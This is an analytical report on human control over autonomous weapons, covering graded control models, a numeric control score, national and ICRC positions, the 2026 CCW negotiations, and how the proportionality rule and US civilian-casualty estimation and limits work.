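Amoroso and Tamburrini base the required level of human control on three jobs they think a person must do. The first is to catch errors that the machine's safeguards miss. Image-recognition software fails in ways people do not, and testers have tricked it into classifying a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. The second is to be answerable in a criminal court if an attack is unlawful. The third is to make the decision to take a life, which they say respect for human dignity requires.

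Criminal responsibility depends on what a commander could foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. If a commander launches a Harpy, a munition that searches for radars, over open country, and the enemy then drives a mobile radar up to a school, the order has a result the commander did not expect. A court might find that the commander neither intended nor knew of the harm to the children. The programmers and the manufacturer could also plead ignorance, which would leave nobody to convict for an unlawful killing.

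Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, thinks a conscientious commander can avoid this by using such weapons only where the conditions for a permissible attack are sure to hold. In her view, a commander who uses them elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that no commander can know in advance whether those conditions will hold in a crowded, fast-changing battle.

They also reject any single rule for all weapons. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, which works for a fixed target but not if civilians arrive after launch. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Their alternative adapts a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

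| Level | What the machine does | What the person does | When the model allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves it before the attack | By agreed exception |
| 4 | Selects and attacks | Watches and can abort | By agreed exception |
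| 5 | Selects and attacks within goals set in advance | Nothing after activation | Never, unless time and space are extremely tight |

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5. For decision-support software, the scale is more detailed than the loop terms because it distinguishes between an officer who chooses from a list of options and one who approves or rejects a single proposal.

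Every weapon has to operate at level 1 or 2 unless states have jointly agreed on an exception for that type of weapon and use. Each exception is an if-then rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks and why, where it operates, and how it works, including whether it loiters, learns or coordinates with others in a swarm.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states might agree to accept level 4 only for weapons that solely defend against objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. Level 3 could cover attacks on targets that people chose at the planning stage, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also cover weapons that target people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert, because an operator who must approve each attack can still notice that someone is wounded or surrendering.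 Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they count against making an exception.

The ban on level 5 applies even if a commander confines the weapon to a particular area. Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, has a mode in which it searches a box the operator has drawn on the map and attacks what it finds there. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan prohibited this mode, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let the crew select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks differently because a person has already chosen everything the missiles will hit, even though the missiles may divide the tanks among themselves.

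### A warship and a town

Suppose a warship's crew switches the Phalanx gun to automatic as missiles approach. The gun is defending the ship, its targets are uncrewed, the surrounding sea is mostly empty, and the gun does not loiter or learn. Under an agreed exception, it could operate at level 4, with an operator ready to override it. Without that exception, the default would apply and an operator would have to select each missile, so the ship could be lost.

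The exception does not apply to an approaching crewed aircraft. At sea, the model would require level 3 for such a target, so the crew would have to approve the shot. But a threshold based on the type of target is reliable only if the target is identified correctly, and in 2003 Patriot's software mistook a British Tornado for a missile.

Suppose an army sends an explosive drone to search a town for a mortar team. The attack is offensive, the targets are people nobody selected in advance, and there are civilians in the streets. The drone loiters and recognises targets with software trained on images. No exception applies, so a person must choose the target, either directly or from suggestions. If jamming cuts the link before anyone has chosen, the drone may not attack. If the pilot has already locked it on to the mortar team, it may finish the attack by itself, because a weapon that homes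 in on a target selected by a person is level 1 in the model. The last-second guidance that Ukrainian developers have added to their drones would therefore be allowed under the model, but a drone that searches on its own after losing contact would not.

A planned strike on a building in the same town could go ahead at level 3. That seems too lenient after the attack in Minab, where the target had become a school years before planning began. An operator who checked only for changes since planning would not have caught this.

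The levels describe a person's formal authority, so an officer who approves a name after twenty seconds is still at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that operators need training in how the machine fails and displays that show why it proposes a target. They don't set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Scoring control with numbers

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, replace levels with a score. They designed it for software that attacks computer systems without a person approving each target, but its five components could apply to any weapon. They are how well the state using the weapon understands it (U), how well it can predict the targets (P), whether someone can abort an action (O), how long there is before the action becomes irreversible (T), and whether anyone outside the unit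 can audit the records (A). Each component scores between 0 and 1, and

control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, gets 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30, which makes 0.44 in total. The pass mark rises with the chance that a target is civilian:

pass mark = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R).

Here π is that chance for the most civilian-looking target, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85, and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. The eleven real operations they examined scored between 0.19 and 0.66. A hypothetical defensive system with a public legal review, complete logs and a switch to stop it scored 0.91.

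Nayak and colleagues gave the most weight to the power to abort because the EU's AI Act and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both stress it. They also cite a study in which military, diplomatic, industry and campaign-group panels often picked oversight, predictability and accountability as important values, but the study did not measure their relative importance. Nobody has measured the weights, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. Nayak and colleagues call the figures illustrative and have designed a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set better weights, but have not yet run it.

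The failing grades don't depend on the weights, because each of the eleven operations fell short on all five components. The only passing grade, which went to an imaginary system, is much less secure. Three separate copies of a language model scored the same systems from the published criteria, and all three gave the imaginary one between 0.80 and 0.82, below the pass mark.

A weighted total also lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. A weapon with full marks on everything except the power to abort, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 and passes at 0.875, although the pass mark is based on an abort score of about 0.93. To prevent this, Nayak and colleagues also set a minimum for each component. But a weapon that meets all five minimums always passes on the total, so the weights no longer affect the result. This leaves five separate requirements, which states could debate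 one by one without agreeing on weights.

The score also does not measure whether an attack is lawful. A state with perfect control over an attack on a hospital would score 1.0, above the pass mark of 0.98. Nayak and colleagues accept that a pass does not prove compliance with the law.

### What the ICRC and governments require

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" and those designed or used "to apply force against persons". The treaty would limit the targets of other autonomous weapons, for example to "military objectives by nature", and restrict how long, how widely and how many times they can attack. They could operate only where there are no civilians, and only under the supervision of a person able to intervene and switch them off in time. In *Autonomous weapons*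 (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference in Geneva, the ICRC again called on states to preserve meaningful human control.

On these terms, the drone hunting a mortar team would be illegal even if it never made a mistake, while Phalanx could stay in use. The proposal is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's model for these two cases, but they object that it has no strict default. The ICRC's rules would allow a new weapon that falls outside both prohibitions, subject to limits, whereas their model would keep it at level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise.

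#### The United States

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. No one has to approve each attack, and the judgment may consist of deciding to switch the weapon on. If the weapon cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

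Most new autonomous weapons must pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before troops receive them. The reviewers include the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They look for evidence from realistic tests that the weapon will work as intended, even against an enemy who adapts, and military lawyers check its legality. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews, so a gun like Phalanx would not need them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

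*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for West Point's Lieber Institute, explains that the word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A system that shoots down drones under heavy attack may need less human input than a munition loitering over a city. In March 2026 American delegates in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The difference matters in a case like Minab, where an officer who sincerely trusted an outdated label would have acted in good faith but with little control over what the missile hit.

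The directive already sorts weapons by type, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, and they think that adopting its categories in law would be a large step towards meaningful human control. They object that the department that issued it can also override or rewrite it. That also matters for contracts. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon resisted extra restrictions on fully autonomous weapons in its dispute with Anthropic and insisted on "any lawful use" of the company's models. It then reached an agreement with OpenAI that refers to existing policy on human control, so the protection in that agreement depends partly on the policy not changing.

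#### Britain, Russia and China

Since 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry says this can mean supervising the weapon in real time or only setting the limits within which it operates. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", since a person can be involved in an attack without being able to stop it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Britain supported further talks within the CCW but did not call for a binding treaty, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

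Russia's delegate told the same meeting that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law of war, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Russia therefore accepts the word "control", which the United States rejected in March, without accepting a common standard for it. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm done in war.

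China told the meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that everyone can accept. In 2018 it publicly backed a legal ban on lethal weapons that act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond what people expect of them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes these criteria as technologically and logically implausible. A ban on weapons with all of these features would leave nearly every real system legal, because few commanders would want a weapon they could not switch off.

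### The US Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists the requirements a weapon must meet to satisfy it. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets and give operators enough data to monitor it.

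These requirements are more specific than the directive. Read strictly, the power to terminate would exclude a munition that nobody can recall after launch, unless a self-destruct timer counts. The records would help investigators establish what the machine proposed and what the operator saw, which nobody outside the armed forces has been able to do for Lavender or Maven. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, similar to what regulators expect from makers of driverless cars, but would not by itself give outsiders access to it.

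The draft would turn the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. It would assign realistic testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would lose two-thirds of its budget under the Pentagon's request. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft sets one fixed threshold, which would bar any autonomous or AI system from making a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. Under the draft, a president could therefore still have a few minutes to approve a plan that software had largely written.

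The text closely follows a Democratic bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee draft. To become law, the provisions would still have to pass the full Senate, survive negotiations with the House of Representatives and be signed by the president.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

The CCW's 128 members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, their group of experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft that the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

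#### What the draft required

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of the draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons is legal. It listed ways for states to provide this:

- a responsible chain of command in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
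- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, for instance through learning during use, without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself

Because of the words "and/or", a weapon with a self-destruct timer could meet the last condition even if no person could stop it after launch. The draft therefore allowed a human to be out of the loop, provided that someone had set tight limits beforehand. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject that arrangement in almost every case. The chair had asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

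The list was also advisory, saying only that states "should" take these measures. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an outright ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control, whatever term the text used for such control. It also asked the group to restore a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Otherwise, a commander could set limits on a weapon without understanding what it would do within them.

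In the final report, which the experts adopted in September, the phrase became "control and human judgment". Austria's delegate complained to the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and other fundamental changes at the last minute. Consensus on the phrase does not necessarily mean agreement on which weapons it rules out. Türkiye joined the consensus but said the phrase adds nothing to existing law and does not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript.

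#### What the November conference decided

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a legally binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s reporting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

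Supporters argued that the existing law of war was not written for targeting decisions by machines. Austria had warned in September that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Jurist reports that Russia considered existing law sufficient and wanted any rules to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and the last session ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

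The compromise gives the group of experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after a decade of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

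The mandate sets little more than a timetable, because the countries that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Some observers and former officers therefore want governments to consider negotiating elsewhere. States did this for the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Such a treaty can still influence countries that do not join, but members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia.

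### Fixed or flexible thresholds

A fixed threshold would require, for example, that a person approve every attack on people. The best reason for such a threshold is that commanders judge what is "appropriate" when they most want to attack. If officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, an army that needed more targets shortened the review until it caught hardly any mistakes. Mako and Al-Thani draw a similar lesson from Gaza. They see advantages in the American approach but think it needs minimum review procedures, and stricter control for high-risk functions, to keep judgment from becoming a formality.

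Fixed rules also limit a race for speed. If each side expects the other to remove its human reviewers, each has a reason to remove its own first. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that keeping attacks at a pace people can follow makes opposing weapons less likely to react to each other and start a battle nobody ordered. Governments have accepted fixed limits before. The CCW banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and in 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

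There is also a strong case for flexibility, because the right threshold depends on error rates, the time available and how well people review decisions. If a person had to approve every shot, some ships would be sunk because their defences fired too late. A rule written in 2028 might still apply when machines make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, because a treaty that needs consensus is hard to amend. Compliance is also difficult to verify. Moving a weapon from level 3 to level 4 may take only a change of settings, which an inspector would not see by looking at the weapon. A state that kept its reviewers could therefore lose to one that secretly removed them.

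Hepworth and colleagues make a different argument for flexibility. They think "control" implies that a person manages each action of each machine, which becomes impractical as each soldier oversees more robots. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on the way many Western armies already delegate. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

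Officers do delegate this way, but it depends on what their subordinates can do. A lieutenant who finds children in a building can see that the order no longer serves its purpose, and a court can punish one who attacks anyway. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate several of the principles behind such delegation as only partly applicable to machines. Until a machine can reliably recognize such situations, a commander who delegates to it has to set much tighter limits.

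Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded model and the US directive would both allow Phalanx, a ship-defence weapon, to fire under supervision. They differ over weapons that no rule mentions. The US approach permits these once the Pentagon's own reviewers are satisfied, while the graded model keeps them at level 1 or 2 until other states agree. Requiring every other state's consent goes too far, since a rival could refuse just to keep a useful defence out of service. But the strict default is right for weapons that search for people among civilians, because nobody has shown error rates low enough to justify less control.

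Investigators can often tell from wreckage and flight records whether a weapon attacked a person, left its permitted area or flew for six hours instead of one, but they can't tell from wreckage whether an officer's judgment was appropriate. A treaty could therefore set firm limits on targets, area and duration while leaving the amount of human judgment flexible, and put the burden of proof on any army that wants an exception. The army could gather its evidence while a person still chose every target, by recording what the software would have attacked and comparing that with the person's choices.

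## The proportionality rule and the casualty limits used with it

The proportionality rule governs how much civilian harm an attack may cause, while limits on targets, area and duration make it less likely that a weapon will encounter civilians. Article 51(5)(b) of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", injury to civilians or damage to civilian objects, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule is also customary law, so it binds every state, including the United States and Israel, which have not joined the treaty.

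To apply the rule, a commander has to estimate the harm, estimate the advantage and then judge whether the harm is too great for the advantage. Armies have detailed methods for estimating the harm, but nothing comparable for the other two steps.

### Civilian harm: "incidental" and "expected"

"Incidental" harm is harm that an attacker foresees but does not aim to cause when attacking a lawful military target. An attack aimed at civilians is illegal whatever its military value, so the proportionality rule does not apply to it. In *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gillard (2018) counts disease as an injury and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, although it is hard to measure. Displacement does not count as incidental harm by itself, but it can give the destruction of a home more weight than the destruction of a shop.

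"Expected" harm is what a reasonable person in the attacker's place would have foreseen with the information available, and lawyers agree that hindsight is irrelevant. An attack that kills forty people in a cellar may still be lawful if no reasonable search would have revealed the cellar. It is unlawful to launch an attack expected to kill forty people for a trivial gain, even if they happen to be out and nobody dies.

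Experts disagree about harm that arrives later. Suppose bombs destroy a power station, the water-treatment plant stops working, and people die of cholera weeks afterwards. The experts who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on how far such deaths count. Gillard argues that they count if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen each step, because the treaty requires the military advantage to be "direct" but sets no such condition for the harm. A long chain of events may make the deaths less likely, which reduces their weight. Gillard excludes harm that someone else inflicts by a separate act, such as when an enemy executes people in revenge for the attack. This reading fits the treaty's wording better than a cut-off based on time or distance.

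At a meeting in 2016, about 20 military, government and academic experts discussed whether children should weigh more than adults. Gisel reports in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* that several held that "a life is a life" in law, and that nobody argued for giving children extra legal weight. One expert wanted to give medical staff more weight because they save other civilians, but most were sceptical. They feared that if some lives could weigh more, armies would soon treat others as weighing less. In practice, many commanders hesitate longer when they expect to kill children. Software that counted every civilian equally would follow the law as these experts read it, but would protect children less than those commanders do.

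### Military advantage: "concrete and direct" and "anticipated"

The advantage must be military. Weakening enemy forces counts, while political gains, lower civilian morale and pressure on the enemy to negotiate do not. The words "concrete and direct" exclude benefits that are barely perceptible or might appear only in the long run.

An advantage can come from several strikes together. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the treaty that they would consider the attack "as a whole". In 1944 the Allies bombed bridges and airfields in the Pas de Calais mainly to make Germany expect a landing there, and the value of those raids depended on the real landing in Normandy. Some lawyers extend the idea to a whole military campaign, which would leave "concrete and direct" with little meaning. Gillard sensibly argues that a commander may group strikes only if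 the advantage of one depends on the others, and must then count the civilian harm from all of them.

The word "anticipated" makes the chance of success relevant. In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, prosecutors argued that a target's value must be weighted by the chance of destroying it. On this view, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of hitting a senior officer offers much less military advantage than one almost sure to kill him. The prosecutors also weighted civilian harm by its probability. The treaty does not settle whether a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty people weighs as much as the near certainty of killing five.

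#### The safety of the attacker's own troops

Lawyers are more divided over whether an army may count the safety of its own soldiers as part of the military advantage. According to Gisel, the experts generally accepted counting it when an attack is meant to defend troops under fire. Destroying a tank that is about to shoot at them brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank when it is not, and can justify more civilian harm.

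Many of the experts refused to count the safety of the attacking soldiers as a military advantage in planned attacks. The soldiers would be safe if the attack did not happen, so the attack does not achieve their safety. Counting it could also let an army justify more civilian deaths by sending more of its own soldiers into danger. A few experts would count it in every attack, because an army that loses fewer soldiers is stronger afterwards.

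Even one of those few set a limit, using NATO's high-altitude bombing in the 1999 Kosovo war as an example. Suppose that destroying a target justifies at most five civilian deaths. The crew would expect to kill five civilians if they bombed from a low altitude, which would put the pilot at risk, and seven if they bombed from a high altitude, where the pilot would be safe. In this expert's view, the pilot's safety cannot justify the two extra deaths.

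The dispute matters less for uncrewed weapons. A drone can fly low, wait or take a second look without risking a pilot, which removes one reason for accepting more civilian harm. Troops on the ground may still depend on a quick strike, however. The ICRC also lists the protection of an army's own forces among the factors that decide which precautions are feasible, so an army that replaces pilots with drones may have to take more precautions.

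### "Excessive" and the reasonable commander

Whether civilian harm is "excessive" depends on the military advantage expected from the attack, and the two have no common unit. Ten deaths may be excessive for a parked lorry but not for a rocket launcher about to fire at a city. The ICRC argued in a 1987 commentary that incidental losses should never be extensive, but many military lawyers reject this because the treaty sets no ceiling. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a stricter test for the war crime, requiring harm to be "clearly excessive", so an attack can break the rule without anyone being guilty of that crime.

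Military manuals mostly give easy examples. A Belgian manual describes bombing an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city as excessive, while a Canadian one describes an air strike on an ammunition dump beside a farmer ploughing a field as acceptable. For cases in between, lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing proposed this standard in 2000. It expected commanders with different backgrounds to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. In 2003, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal referred to a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator".

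Gisel records disagreement over how objective this standard is. One expert thought it was bound to be subjective, even if the commander was honest. Another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective evaluation, and that armies train officers on realistic scenarios to give them a shared sense of what is reasonable. But some experts had seen different armies give radically different answers to the same scenario. One expert saw no clear answer on the proportionality of a strike that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, and two junior commanders, but would also kill about 15 civilians, destroy a house and damage a school.

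Courts have done little to clarify the proportionality rule. In 2011, judges in the Gotovina case ruled that it was excessive to fire twelve shells, from about 25 kilometres away, at an apartment where the Serb leader Milan Martić was thought to be. Appeal judges rejected the analysis the next year because it lacked a concrete assessment of the military advantage. Technologically advanced armies usually document their own assessments but rarely publish them. The rule can exclude extreme attacks, but in less extreme cases two reasonable commanders may lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same strike.

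### The duty to cancel

Article 57(2)(b) of the treaty requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Gillard applies this duty to anyone who can still stop the attack, including a pilot or a single soldier. Britain has declared that the duty binds only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack.

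The duty usually arises when something changes, for instance when a crew sees a crowd that planners did not expect. It does not require a pilot to repeat the commander's assessment on the same facts. The crew may know how many people are near the target but not how valuable the target is, while headquarters may know the target's value but not how many people are nearby. Gillard therefore treats "apparent" as a high threshold, and says that crews who are unsure should report what they see so that someone with all the information can decide. Reporting requires a working communication link and enough time to use it.

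The duty to cancel a disproportionate attack lasts as long as someone can stop the weapon, so a judgment made before launch can satisfy only the separate duty not to launch such an attack. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, explains that armies cannot rely only on earlier estimates of harm and must account for changes on the ground.

Armies may lawfully fire artillery shells, which nobody can recall, but little is likely to change in the thirty seconds before a shell lands. Much more can change while a munition spends an hour searching for radars. On the British reading, the duty to cancel an attack would not apply if nobody could stop the munition. Taken alone, that reading would give an army a reason to choose a weapon it cannot recall, or not to watch one it has launched.

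Two other parts of Article 57 count against that result because they require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation and to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. A commander who has a munition with a reliable link but chooses one without it must justify that choice.

A judgment before launch is therefore enough only if the facts behind it will very probably still hold when the weapon strikes, either because the flight is short or because civilians cannot enter the area. Otherwise, a person or the machine has to be able to detect a change in those facts and stop the attack. The treaty does not specify to whom it must become "apparent" that the expected civilian harm would be excessive, so its wording alone does not settle whether a software check is enough.

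### Other kinds of proportionality

Lawyers also use the word "proportionality" for several other tests. When a state defends itself against an armed attack, proportionality limits its use of force to what is needed to stop that attack. A state can therefore fight a lawful war and still carry out a disproportionate strike. Human rights law allows police to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, so they may not shoot a sleeping suspect, although a soldier may lawfully attack a sleeping enemy soldier. Constitutional courts ask whether a restriction on a right serves a legitimate purpose, goes no further than necessary and does more good than harm.

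The rule in Article 51 weighs the civilian harm from an attack against the military advantage of that same attack. It does not compare the number of dead on each side of a war, although people often make that comparison in public debate.

### A fighter at home and a command post under a clinic

Suppose an army learns that a low-ranking fighter sleeps at home with his wife, a parent and four children. If he belongs to the enemy's forces, he is a lawful target even when asleep, but his relatives are not. If an adult relative's status is in doubt, the treaty requires the attacker to presume that person is a civilian. A bomb that destroys the house will probably kill all six relatives and perhaps some neighbours.

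The military advantage of the attack is that it removes one fighter. That advantage depends on what he would have done next and how easily the enemy can replace him, not on what he did in the past. Israel's High Court has suggested that soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from a porch even if a neighbour or passer-by is harmed, but that bombing the building and harming scores of people would be disproportionate. The sleeping fighter is less of a threat than the sniper, so six expected deaths are very hard to justify unless he is about to do something unusually dangerous. The army should also consider attacking him when he is away from his family, because it must take feasible precautions even if the harm would not be excessive.

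The army might argue that killing a thousand such fighters would cripple the enemy. But if the strikes form a single attack, their civilian harm has to be added up too. The army would then be weighing a thousand fighters against about 6,000 civilians, which is no easier to defend.

In a second, harder case, the enemy directs a brigade from a command post beneath a clinic with thirty patients and ten staff. Placing it there is unlawful, but under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A clinic loses its special protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role, but normally only after the attacker has given a warning and reasonable time to comply. Even then, possible harm to the patients and staff counts as incidental harm. Read literally, the rule excludes any wounded soldiers among them because it mentions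 only civilians, though some lawyers think customary law includes them.

A warning can reduce both the expected harm and the military advantage, because the patients may leave but so may the enemy officers. The advantage also depends on whether a bomb can reach the command post and whether the officers have another place to work. Some reasonable commanders might accept dozens of deaths if the officers are directing an offensive and have no backup, but the same number would probably be excessive if the officers could resume work in another bunker within an hour. The expected harm also includes the loss of the clinic and foreseeable deaths among people who can no longer get treatment.

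In 2009 a German colonel ordered an air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen. Germany's federal prosecutor decided in 2010 that even if the colonel had to expect several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been disproportionate to destroying the fuel and disrupting the Taliban's regional command.

In both cases, whether the strike is proportionate depends heavily on how quickly the enemy would replace the fighter or move the command post. Cameras and heat sensors cannot show that, though they might show how many people are in the clinic or the fighter's house.

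### How armies estimate civilian harm

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out a five-level method. Analysts start with a simple check and move to a more detailed one if they cannot rule out harm to civilians or civilian buildings.

| Level | Type of analysis | What analysts try to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Whether there is anything civilian or specially protected near the target |
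| 2 | General, for guided weapons | Whether guided weapons could be used without endangering it |
| 3 | Weaponeering | Which weapon and fuse would keep the dangerous effects away from it |
| 4 | Refined | Whether further measures would reduce the danger enough |
| 5 | Casualty | How many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure |

Each weapon has a collateral effects radius, the distance within which it could harm civilians or damage their buildings. Analysts can reduce the danger by setting a bomb to explode underground, which contains the fragments, or by choosing a direction of attack that sends most fragments away from a school. They can also move the aiming point or take account of walls in the way. Some measures protect one group of people but endanger another. For example, an explosion above ground does less damage to buildings but is more dangerous to anyone outdoors.

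At level 5, analysts estimate casualties by combining the affected area with tables of population density and a factor for the weapon's effects. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a house covers 200 square metres, the tables give three people per 100 square metres at night, and the weapon would probably kill or injure half of those inside. The estimate is 2 × 3 × 0.5, or three casualties. Analysts can replace the standard density with observations of when people come and go.

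The instruction lists important gaps in the method, which assumes that weapons work as designed and does not account for passing pedestrians or cars whose presence nobody can predict. It does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns or many weapons fired directly from aircraft. The method also depends on a correct description of the target. If a label is outdated, as was reported in Minab, analysts may count a school as part of the target instead of as something to protect.

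The Joint Chiefs treat the estimate as an aid and tell commanders not to use it as the only reason to delay firing on a lawful target. Defense Daily describes a later version of the instruction, CJCSI 3160.01C, as classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the military has closed these gaps.

### Casualty limits in American practice

A casualty limit is a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is barred. American documents call it a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, a target with an estimate above the limit falls in the category "CDE 5-High" and then goes through a separate review for sensitive targets.

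Casualty limits have varied by war and region. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Michael Gordon of the *New York Times*, air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and Rumsfeld approved them all. An opinion article in the *Los Angeles Times* (2017) described limits that varied by region for political reasons. Gisel reports that limits in later conflicts fell from double figures to single figures and sometimes to zero, with exceptions for troops under fire.

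A lower limit makes officers justify a strike to someone senior, who usually has more lawyers and information and is less invested in a target the team has tracked for weeks. But approval takes time, and armies can relax the requirement by letting lower-ranking officers give it. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that the Pentagon had let the general running the war, Sean MacFarland, approve riskier strikes that had previously needed approval from US Central Command. Coalitions can also avoid a limit altogether. Experts at the 2016 meeting knew of cases in which a country without such a procedure had carried out a mission in place of an ally that would have needed higher approval.

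Even a casualty limit of zero does not prevent civilian deaths. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a strike at Hatra, Iraq, that a military investigation found had violated that limit. The civilians who died had been travelling in cars that stopped at an Islamic State checkpoint. The standard casualty estimate leaves out passing traffic of this kind.

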